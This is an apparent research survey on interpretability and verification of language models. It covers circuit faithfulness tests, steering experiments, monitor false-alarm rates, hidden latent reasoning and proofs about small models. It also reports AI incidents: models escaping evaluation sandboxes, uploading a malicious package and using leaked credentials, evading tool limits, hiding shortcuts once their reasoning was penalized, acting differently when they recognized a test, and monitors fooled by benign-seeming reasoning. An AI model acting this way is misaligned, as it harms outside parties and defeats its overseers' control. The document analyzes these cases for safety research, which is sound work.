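This defense would be convincing if the researchers had chosen the deletions without looking at the result, but pruning uses the result to search a huge number of combinations for the rare ones that help. The collapse after deletion shows that the circuit contains something important, but not that it is complete or that its nodes play the roles shown in the diagram.

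### Tests on new inputs

A simpler approach is to use the circuit to predict how the intact model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Gao and colleagues did this with their list-closing circuit and correctly predicted two kinds of mistake. The intact model's mistakes on long lists also closely followed the strength of the channel thought to track nesting depth. This supports the proposed mechanism as well as the predicted answer, and is probably the best evidence of faithfulness for any of the weight-sparse circuits.

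Such tests need little computing power, but someone has to think of the right inputs. Drori's same-gender sentences were informative because he already knew which wrong rule to look for. A systematic test searches for the inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits from ordinary models, and two of the circuits failed to match the full model on their worst inputs.

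Even on fixed inputs, a circuit's faithfulness score can depend on how researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports an example with a circuit for refusing requests. Under a milder replacement of activations, the circuit recovered 85% of the gap in the refusal measure, but under a harsher one it pushed the model toward complying, a reversal that a score that can't go below zero would have hidden.

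The toolkit's developers also used circuits to decide which parts of a model to remove when compressing it. Across ten ways of ranking the parts, higher faithfulness scores were associated with worse performance after compression (rank correlation −0.78). A high score from one type of ablation evidently doesn't guarantee that a circuit is safe to act on, though one experiment doesn't show that faithfulness scores are useless.

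### Correlation and intervention in the other evidence

The same standard applies to the readings from other models. Some rest only on correlation, while others come from interventions such as ablation:

| Claim | Evidence | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer neurons match their labels | Correlation | Sorting new passages by the label |
| Eleven neurons produce "eat" | Intervention | Zeroing all other MLP neurons on the same prompt |
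| One of them represents hunger | Both | Reading its top passages, then reversing its activation |
| About 200 neurons in Llama control verb agreement | Intervention | Averaging all other neurons on new sentences |
| A weight matters when a short rule is true | Intervention | Removing the weight at selected tokens in new text |
| A BDH synapse tracks currencies | Correlation | Comparing its value on 100 new sentences |
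| BDH's strong connections form clusters | Neither | Comparing the graph with random ones |

The Sparse Transformer has some of the better causal evidence. When Korznikov and colleagues reversed the hunger neuron, "eat" became less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. We would expect this if the neuron's label is right, and the test doesn't depend on deleting the rest of the network. The evidence for the 11-neuron circuit is weaker. The researchers searched for a set of neurons that works on one prompt and then tested it on the same prompt, so effects that helpfully cancelled out could have influenced which neurons they chose.

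A stricter test should take fairly little compute with exact sparsity, because an adversary would have far fewer active neurons to combine than in a dense model. The test would still have to allow for neurons that become active only after others are deleted, because the gate always lets the strongest remaining neurons through.

The evidence for verb agreement in Llama is stronger in one respect, because Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each type of sentence and tested them on 40 new pairs. They also ranked the neurons by estimated effect instead of searching for the combination with the best final score. Drori expects circuits found through such estimates to be more faithful than pruned ones for this reason, although he hasn't tested it. However, the new pairs used the same templates, so testing on them would not reveal a shortcut that works throughout a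 template. Replacing all other neurons with averages can also hide cancellations.

BDH's currency synapse has been shown only to correlate with mentions of currencies, so it may have no influence on the next word.

The clusters in BDH's weight graph also lack a causal test. Even if BDH ran well on its strong connections alone, the weak ones might still matter. They have both signs, so deleting all of them could appear harmless because their effects cancel. A better test would delete different subsets of the weak connections and check whether the predictions stay the same on texts from several languages and topics.

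## Reading and changing internal signals while the model runs

Tracing even a simple circuit by hand can take a researcher a day, but someone who operates a model needs internal signals they can read, and if necessary change, while it is producing an answer. Several experiments have shifted a model's output in the expected direction by changing a few neurons, but they rarely measured what else changed. There is much less evidence for live monitoring, and if the behavior a monitor looks for is rare, most of its alarms would be false even if the monitor is accurate.

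### What makes a unit a usable hook

Operators can use a neuron or synapse as a hook if they can find it, log it with little overhead, interpret it on new inputs and predict what happens when they change it. Designs with built-in interpretability help most with finding and logging. A complete log of the Sparse Transformer's MLPs needs at most 40 activations per token, compared with 286,000 for the largest Gemma 3.

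BDH has over a billion synapses per layer, which the trained version never stores, but an operator who already knows which synapse to watch can track it without the others. At each token, they read the activations of its two neurons, multiply them and add the product to a running total that decays at the model's own rate. If the model also rotates its memory, they need the activation of the x neuron's partner and a second running total. Watching 100 synapses therefore requires reading at most 300 activations per token.

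No architecture guarantees the other two conditions. A label that fits a neuron's strongest activity in children's stories may not fit its activity in a legal contract, and operators can't determine from even a correct label how much to increase or decrease the neuron's activity.

### Steering experiments

Steering means changing activations during a run to push the output in a chosen direction. For example, Korznikov and colleagues set the activation of the hunger neuron in their circuit for "eat" to −5 times its usual value, which made verbs of eating much less likely.

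This is an extreme change. If the neuron normally adds a·v to the layer's output, deleting it subtracts a·v, while setting its activation to −5a subtracts 6a·v. ReLU never produces a negative activation, so the later layers never received a negative contribution from this neuron during training. The researchers describe the result for one prompt and give no numbers.

In their deletion experiments on 16 prompts, deleting three neurons cut the probability of "cry" from 84% to less than a fifth of that, and deleting four was enough for "table". For "mirror" and "read", deleting circuits of up to 50 neurons never lowered the probability that much, because other pathways supported the same word. An operator would have to test each case to learn whether a few neurons control the output.

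Takahashi and colleagues steered whole passages in their largest TopK model. They added a fixed amount, typically between 5 and 30, to one coordinate at every token. Without steering, the model continued "Once upon a time," with a story about two brothers. These are the results of raising four labeled coordinates:

| Coordinate's label | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| Science | A young man visits scientists and explains what is happening |
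| History | Romans and Greeks call people "primitive" |
| Work | A power plant and a challenging project, followed by repetition about a huge engine |
| Number | Little except number words, with no sentences |

The topic matched the label each time, but raising the "number" coordinate also left the model unable to write coherently. The paper shows one sample per coordinate and doesn't report how often steering worked, how much it reduced fluency or what raising a random coordinate would do.

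Some side effects come from the TopK gate itself, because increasing one concept's value can remove another concept that the model was using. Suppose the gate keeps the two largest of three coordinates with values 3, 2 and 1. Adding 5 to the last one before the gate gives 3, 2 and 6, so the gate keeps the 3 and the 6 and removes the 2.

Arora and colleagues provide the most convincing steering result. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. The researchers sorted 23 neurons from their Llama circuit into six groups and multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. We would expect this if these neurons carry the intermediate step, whereas general damage to the model would be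 less likely to produce another state's capital.

Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state". The researchers selected one factor per group, so this doesn't show that any factor would work. They then scaled a single neuron's activation to between 0 and 2 times its original value on 50 such questions. In most of them, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

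The 50 questions all have the same form, and the researchers tracked only the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. An operator who wanted to leave this neuron switched off would also need to know how doing so affects the model on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of effect when they fixed a query in their string-closing circuit and checked the loss across their training data. Running the same check during steering would take little compute.

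### Merging two BDH models

An operator might also want to add or remove a whole ability. Pathway suggests that BDH's modularity makes this possible and cites the merging experiment by Kosowski and colleagues. The researchers joined the French and Portuguese copies of their English–Spanish model, each with 24,576 neurons and 19 million parameters, into one model with 38 million parameters. They averaged the parameters that don't belong to particular neurons, such as the token embeddings.

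These are the losses before any further training (lower is better):

| Translation | Spanish base | French copy | Portuguese copy | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| French to English | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Portuguese to English | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| English to Spanish | 0.35 | 2.57 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| English to French | 2.21 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 0.77 |
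| English to Portuguese | 2.27 | 2.54 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

A loss of 0.36 means that the model typically gives the correct next byte a probability of about 70%. Merging lowers that probability only to 67% for translation from French into English, but it lowers it from 73% to 46% for English into French. When asked to translate "This is a clear statement" into French, the merged model once wrote "C'está uma declaração clare", a mixture of French and Portuguese. Kosowski and colleagues report that a small amount of training on all the language pairs restored the model's proficiency.

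The merged model works at all because BDH's neurons communicate by adding their contributions to a shared space of 256 numbers. For the French and Portuguese halves,

E·y = E_F·y_F + E_P·y_P.

A model that writes English without using the source has a loss of about 0.65, and the Portuguese copy does worse than this on French input. The merged model still reaches 0.40, so the Portuguese half evidently interferes little with the French half. The interference is much stronger when the model has to write French, probably because each half favors output in its own language.

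This result is good evidence that separately trained abilities can be combined, but weak evidence that BDH keeps each ability in one place, because the researchers chose the locations. A model trained on all three languages from the start might spread each language across all its neurons. The two halves use the shared space in compatible ways because both started as the same Spanish model. Two unrelated models would probably not combine this well.

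Averaging the predictions of the two copies would be a useful control, and it might work about as well as merging them. Merging two related transformers would also help, since their MLP neurons add their outputs in a similar way. Even if averaging works as well, merging could give operators a hook with a known location. They could train an ability separately, attach it as a block of neurons and log how active that block is.

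### Live monitoring and false alarms

Pathway also suggests that users "may be able to" watch synapses in real time to see which concepts are active during a decision and to intervene when the model goes wrong. This is technically plausible because calculating the values of a few chosen synapses takes little compute. But Pathway gives no alarm threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate, and its example tracks currencies rather than anything unsafe.

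The test of the currency synapse gives only a rough idea of how well such an alarm would work. The synapse ranked a currency sentence above a politics sentence in 94.7% of pairs. If its values were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of politics sentences would correctly flag about 74% of currency sentences. Flagging 90% of currency sentences would raise the false alarm rate to about 16%.

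Suppose a much better monitor detects 90% of harmful requests with 5% false alarms, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 4,995. The precision, meaning the share of alarms that are correct, is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last 10% of cases:

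| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

With perfect detection and 5% false alarms, the precision would still be only 2.0%.

A monitor with 1.8% precision can still be used to select requests for a slower, more careful check. It narrows 100,000 requests to about 5,100 that contain 90% of the harmful ones. It would be a poor basis for blocking requests automatically, because it would block about 55 harmless requests for every harmful one.

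Checking every token makes the problem worse. Even if the false-alarm rate per token is 0.01%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming errors on different tokens are independent. In practice, errors will often cluster, particularly for a synapse, whose value stays high for some time after the event that raised it.

This persistence also makes an alarm harder to interpret. A high value on a currency synapse may reflect a mention of dollars several sentences earlier that is irrelevant to the current decision. The layer uses that value only when the synapse's x neuron is active, so an operator should multiply the value by the neuron's current activation to measure what the synapse contributes now.

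### Reasoning without written steps

Internal signals matter less if a model writes out its reasoning, because a monitor can read the text. Written reasoning may be incomplete, but checking it takes little work and no knowledge of the model's neurons. Some developers now want to move reasoning out of text. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026) that putting reasoning into words is not the best way to reason.

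Pathway's BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters released in August 2026, reasons without words. Its developers tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. BDH-CQ solved 118 (29.5%) of the 400 public evaluation puzzles within two attempts, at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle.

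As Pathway explains, the model keeps two kinds of state. It first reads the examples into a memory S. It then updates a separate workspace H many times before producing an answer:

H_(r+1) = F(H_r, S).

The model turns only its final workspace into a grid. The intermediate steps produce no text for a monitor to read, but they matter, since the score rose from 21% at the lowest reasoning setting to 27% at the middle one and 29.5% at the highest.

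There appears to be no published interpretation of these hidden steps. The *BDH-CQ* paper analyzes only the model's answers and acknowledges that they don't show which rule the model followed. A wrong grid could come from the right rule applied incompletely or from a narrower rule applied completely.

In some of the paper's puzzles, a marker in the corner determines which of two rules applies. The model solved 68 of 120 such puzzles, compared with all 40 in a control where the marker changed but the rule didn't. The answers can't show whether the model failed to connect the marker with a rule or chose the right rule but applied it badly. A readable workspace could distinguish the two if it had a neuron that reliably tracked the chosen rule.

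The original BDH has identifiable neurons, but it isn't clear how far this carries over to the workspace of BDH-CQ. Pathway keeps the workspace's dimensions, update rules and implementation details proprietary. The co-authors from Bielik AI and New York University who reproduced the score had no access to the weights. People without access to the units can't read or change them while the model runs, however interpretable they may be.

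Work on other models suggests that hidden reasoning can be partly readable. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI, a model that reasons in vectors after learning from a teacher, on calculations in which each step needs the previous result. The researchers could decode all the intermediate results from the hidden states when there were two or three steps. On longer problems, they found mainly the later results, because the model followed only part of the sequence. An inspector who expects to find every step may therefore look for results that the model never computed.

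Hidden reasoning could also be hard to steer. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Gilpin, 2026) treats reasoning models as systems that move through a space of possible states. On hard problems, they can spend a long time near almost correct solutions. As problems get harder, the boundaries between regions of starting states that lead to different outcomes also become more intricate. Near such a boundary, a tiny change to the state can lead to a different answer, so the same intervention might work on an easy puzzle but have an unpredictable effect on a hard one. The finding is more encouraging for monitoring, because a stalled state could be a sign of difficulty even if nobody can interpret its coordinates.

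### Training against a signal

If a signal reliably indicates bad behavior, developers might be tempted to train the model to keep it low. They could minimize

task loss + λ × signal,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can reduce this total by stopping the behavior, but also by continuing it in a way that the signal no longer detects. The penalty rewards both equally.

In BDH, rescaling a neuron's weights can avoid such a penalty by changing the neuron's synapses without changing any output. If the rescaling cuts the neuron's activation in y to a tenth, all synapses with that neuron on the y side also fall to a tenth of their value. A monitor with a fixed threshold would stop triggering even though the model's behavior had not changed. Recalibrating the monitor would fix this, but it would be harder to notice if training moved the computation to neurons that nobody was monitoring.

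Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the text would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

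This is only an analogy, because Google's result concerned text, not neurons. Neurons could hold up better under such training. A model may be able to leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning and still take it, but silencing a neuron used in the computation forces the model to do that work elsewhere. However, models can often do this. The Sparse Transformer could still predict "mirror" after losing its main circuit, even though it hadn't been trained to compensate for the loss.

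Developers can reduce the risk by using a signal only to detect problems and keeping it out of the training objective. This is difficult because the pressure can also be indirect. If they retrain a model whenever the signal flags a problem and release the first version it doesn't flag, they are selecting for models that don't trigger the signal, whether or not the underlying behavior is gone. To tell whether the signal still works, they would need a separate test of the behavior that plays no part in choosing the model.

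## System-level verification and the limits of inspection

A company that lets a language model handle money needs to know, for example, that the agent will not pay an unapproved account. Whether that is true depends on the model, the tools it can call, its permissions, the other programs and models it works with, and the people who send it documents. System-level verification means establishing how the whole deployed system behaves. Reading a model's neurons or synapses can't replace it, at least with current methods. But tests of the whole system also have serious gaps, and inspection can help close some of them.

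### Claims about a whole system

Imagine an agent that translates suppliers' invoices and pays them through a payment tool. Nobody can check the claim about accounts until someone has made it precise:

for every input in D and every time t up to T, if the agent pays account a at time t, then a is on the approved list A_t.

Here D is the range of inputs the claim covers, and T is how long it must hold. The list depends on time because the company adds and removes accounts. An agent might satisfy the claim for genuine invoices but not for forged ones, or for a day but not for a year.

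Testing means running the whole system on a sample of cases and counting the failures. It requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it directly covers only the sample.

A runtime check examines each action before it takes effect. The payment tool could compare every account with the approved list and refuse any that isn't on it. Other checks use a model to judge the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

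A formal proof shows that a claim follows, for every case in D, from a precise description of the system. If that description is wrong, the proof does not guarantee that the claim holds for the actual system.

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in a structured argument about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In an early risk report (2025), Anthropic argues in this style that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report excludes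 threats in which people's intentional harmful actions are central, so a company worried about fraudsters would need a different argument.

The approved-list check shows that a claim about a system can be easier to verify than a claim about the model inside it. If the tool blocks payments to unlisted accounts, the agent can't use it to make one, whatever the model's neurons do. But this protects the company only if the agent has no other way to move the money, and capable models sometimes find ways that nobody planned. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and exploited a basic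 software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved US government websites, although Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports a more serious incident, in which models in internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The incident shows that a barrier around a model needs to be tested against that model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these evaluations, so we can't infer how often such breaches would happen in ordinary use.

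### From a correct reading to a wrong payment

The argument that inspection can't replace system-level verification has five premises:

1. The claim covers a whole system, many inputs and a long period.
2. A readable unit reports events in one component.
3. People can read only some of the units.
4. A correct label doesn't determine what happens next.
5. Components can behave differently together than they do alone.

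Suppose the translation agent runs on a Dragon Hatchling (BDH) model, and the company hasn't yet added the approved-list check. A forged Spanish invoice asks for 1,250 pounds and gives a fraudster's account number. The currency synapse strengthens at "libras esterlinas", as its label predicts, and the agent pays the fraudster.

The reading covered one invoice, but at 200 payments per working day the agent makes about 50,000 payments a year. If it pays a wrong account once in 100,000 payments on average, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in a year, and an inspector who studies a few hundred invoices will almost certainly see no such error. A reading could cover all of these payments only if it showed a rule that the model follows on every input, which is far more than a label provides.

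The synapse also belongs to the translation model, but the list of approved accounts is in a database. Even inspecting the whole model can't show whether that list is up to date. This limit matters less when the failure starts inside the model. If the model had changed a digit while copying a genuine account number, an inspector might have found the error in its activations before the wrong number reached the payment tool.

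Researchers have found only a few readable synapses in BDH, and none of them tracks account numbers or forged documents. An inspector who watches for currencies therefore has no reason to suspect this invoice. Coverage is partial with current methods, but that could change, and this premise would not hold for a fully explained model.

The label also isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. "Pay in pounds" and "do not pay in pounds" both mention a currency, so both should strengthen the synapse. Predicting the payment requires knowing how later layers use the signal, and a circuit that seems to show this may not match what the model actually computes.

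A real incident shows how far an action can diverge from a correct assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on several cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' prompts told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the environment as a simulation.

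Researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A monitor that correctly detected "the model has noticed that this is real" would therefore have been a poor predictor of the model's next action. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. This experiment measured text, not neurons, but a neuron with the same meaning would raise the same problem.

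Components can also fail in combination even when each works as intended and could pass its own tests. Suppose a genuine Spanish invoice is for "1.250" pounds, meaning 1,250. The model copies the number exactly, but the payment tool reads the dot as a decimal point, as is usual in English, and pays one pound and 25 pence.

Anthropic found a similar combined failure when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the PyPI incident. One monitor, which uses a second model to review transcripts for sabotage and reckless behavior, flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning presented them as harmless steps in a simulation. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. It caught another incident with the reasoning left in, so a separate test of the monitor on such cases could easily have missed how the two models would interact.

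Better inspection of the model could overcome partial coverage and show what follows from a signal. It would still leave out the database, the payment tool and the people who send invoices, so the argument for system-level verification holds even if interpretability improves a good deal.

### Longer tasks and combined models

Kosowski and colleagues, the researchers behind BDH, distinguish "Interpretable AI" from "Axiomatic AI". In their terms, Interpretable AI gives an approximate understanding of what a model is doing now, but does not necessarily show where its actions will lead. Axiomatic AI would also explain how the model can be expected to behave over time.

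They say earlier tests don't validate a black-box model if it works autonomously on a task longer than those in the tests, or if developers combine it with other models after testing each one only separately. They consider such a model or system unfit for higher-risk autonomous use. The translation agent could easily run into both problems. Its tests might cover single invoices, while a month-end run processes thousands with the same memory. The company might also add a second model that approves payments based on the first one's translations.

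Anthropic's replays suggest that length matters even over a few steps. The researchers inserted a reminder that the model should interact only with systems named in its task, and measured how often it stopped:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder would have looked quite effective in a test that always gave it immediately before the action. The incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic is now extending its evaluations to runs of thousands of turns and to settings with several agents, the two cases that Kosowski and colleagues describe.

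*The Dragon Hatchling* proposes a theory of very large models, similar to the physics of gases, where pressure and temperature can be predicted without tracking each molecule. If the distribution of BDH models with n neurons approaches a limit as n grows, large models should share certain properties. Researchers could then predict behavior over long periods from observations over short ones, with a known probability of error.

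Kosowski and colleagues have not proved this for trained models. They introduce the limit with an "if", and they call bounds on how well reasoning generalizes over time an "ultimate goal". Such a bound might guarantee, with 99% confidence, that at most one long task in 10,000 goes wrong. The formal results in their paper mainly concern what BDH can express, not whether a trained model will keep to its task.

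Even with a proof that the limit exists, researchers would still need to know how large a model has to be before the limit describes it well. The theory also concerns systems of many uniform neurons, and a payment tool, a database and a fraudster are very different from these.

### Proofs about small models

With a complete explanation of a model, researchers could use formal methods to guarantee how the model behaves on every input, without relying on samples or labels. This is the best reason to think that inspection might eventually provide much of the verification that models need. Researchers have produced such guarantees, but only for very small models or very narrow claims.

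In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the integer just below it, then copies what it attends to. For 41, 40, 7 and 5, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so 41 gets the highest score.

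There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. A shorter proof uses the model's structure. Take the sequence 41, 7, 20, 5. If the model is right on every simpler sequence that keeps the 41 and the final 5 but mixes in only one of the other numbers, such as 41, 7, 7, 5 and 41, 20, 20, 5, it must also be right on the original. The shortest proofs also rely on the explanation of how the head compares and copies numbers:

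| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out small parts of the model, and the proof has to assume that these parts do as much harm as possible. This makes the proof similar to adversarial ablation. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same kind tended to give better guarantees for models that matched the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to judge explanations, because getting a good guarantee from a short proof requires an accurate and simple explanation.

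Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to using this method on larger models. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each error was small. But they couldn't explain why the errors didn't accumulate, so they had to assume the worst combination in the proof. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. This could happen in many more places in a model with dozens of layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has about a million times as many parameters as the models they studied. A 70% guarantee would also be useless for payments, whatever the size of the model.

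Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proved a narrower claim about a model roughly the size of GPT-2 Small. The task was to close a string with the right quotation mark, which the weight-sparse transformer did with a nine-edge circuit. Somani removed the model's normalization steps, replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs, and then adjusted only the parameters attached to those programs. The resulting circuit has three edges. A solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, checked it on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The check showed that, on this list, the circuit always chose the right mark, irrelevant changes to the prompt never affected its choice, and every edge mattered for some prompts.

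Somani also proved that the choice survives small changes to the model's final vector. Suppose the right mark leads the wrong one by a score of m, and their output weights differ by d_1, d_2 and so on. If each coordinate of the vector can shift by up to ε, the lead shrinks by at most

ε · (|d_1| + |d_2| + …).

If the lead is 0.2 and the differences are 2, −1 and 1, the choice is safe for any ε below 0.2/4 = 0.05. In Somani's circuit, the choice was safe for every prompt up to an ε of about 0.015.

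This last result covers infinitely many possible vectors, which no test could do. But the proofs concern only the choice between two quotation marks, and for a fixed list of prompts, running the circuit would also show that it always chooses correctly. More importantly, the proofs apply to a model that Somani rebuilt so that it could be verified. On a similar bracket-matching task, the extracted circuit agreed exactly with the model only when it included all 144 attention heads.

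In Somani's experiments with a model of about 8,000 parameters, further training after the programs replaced the attention heads restored performance, but the model learned to bypass the programs. A proof about the programs would then have been little help in understanding how the model reached its answers, so Somani restricted the training to prevent new bypasses.

Other work faces similar limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that provably agree with the model over a continuous range of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a mechanism found on one input also operates on similar ones. Its largest multi-layer demonstration used four layers of an artificial transformer, and its pruning example used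 a model with 1,218 parameters.

Apart from the problem of size, a proof about the model alone would not stop the fraud. If researchers proved that the translation model copies every account number exactly, it would still copy the fraudster's number from the forged invoice, and the agent would pay it. A proof about the whole agent would have to include the tool and the database, and it still couldn't show that the company had approved the right accounts. For now, the company would gain more from proving that the few lines of code that refuse unlisted accounts are correct, and that proof would not require explaining the model.

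### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Relying on tests alone has its own problems, beginning with a simple statistical limit. If the agent fails independently with probability p on each payment, the chance of n payments without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At 50,000 payments a year, that could still mean up to 50 wrong payments. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

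These figures apply only if the test invoices resemble the ones the agent will receive. An agent tested only on last year's genuine invoices could pass all 3,000 trials and still pay every forged one. The failure rate can also rise even though the agent hasn't changed, because once fraudsters find a type of forged invoice that it pays, they will send more of them.

A small number of runs can easily miss a serious problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. At that rate, a set of five runs would include no such actions about 31% of the time. More runs also don't help if the test leaves out the conditions in which the problem appears. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning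 of misalignment as severe as in the PyPI incident. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no solution within the permitted scope.

Developers can add past failures to their tests and use them to check new safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI described adding new safeguards and replaying tasks in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. This is useful evidence about known failures, but it can't show how the safeguards would handle new ones.

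Models may also recognize that they are in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral alignment evaluations. In one test, Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to grade a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming. The prompt warned that discovery would prevent the model's deployment. The model sometimes graded the transcript honestly only because it correctly inferred that it was in a test, so counting its honest answers would have overestimated its honesty outside tests.

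Simulated tests can also overstate how harmfully a model would behave. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI scenario in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so they might behave better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. The simulated results are therefore only a rough estimate of how often these models would take such actions in practice, and it isn't clear whether that estimate is too high or too low.

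### Causes, test cases and hidden signals

Inspection can help with several of these problems. If an agent pays the wrong account, a test result shows only that it failed. Internal signals might show whether the model misread the account number or copied it correctly from a forged invoice. The company would need to improve the model if it misread the number, or its checks on suppliers if the invoice was forged.

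Inspection can also suggest what to test. If researchers found that the agent's decision to pay depends strongly on a neuron for the word "verified", wherever that word appears, testers could put "verified" into a forged invoice. A random sample of genuine invoices might never reveal the problem. Researchers have already used the list-closing circuit in a weight-sparse transformer to help find inputs that expose this kind of flaw.

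Internal signals can reveal how much a test result depends on the model's awareness of being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, quotes an experiment from one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. When researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with the difference between tests and ordinary conversations, misaligned behavior increased moderately. Suppressing random directions had a much smaller effect. Ordinary tests had therefore probably made this model look somewhat better aligned than it was. Suppressing a direction can have side effects, so the increase is only a rough estimate of how much worse the model behaves outside tests.

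The evidence from the PyPI incident is weaker. Anthropic examined 234 actions for which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning, using a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 of them (19%), the description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. With a second tool, Anthropic found that activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more common where the model called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in a control (8.2%). Both results suggest that the model had doubts it didn't express.

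Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, partly because the first tool can produce fabricated output. The company trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Both tools are also post-hoc, and nobody has shown that built-in readable units could reveal unspoken doubts in a model this capable.

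Developers already use internal signals as one part of a larger system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection: models in research run in isolated environments without internet access, models in internal use are tested for alignment and closely monitored, and publicly released models have further safeguards against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI can also stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. This limits how long a failure lasts, but it would be too slow to stop a payment that takes one second.

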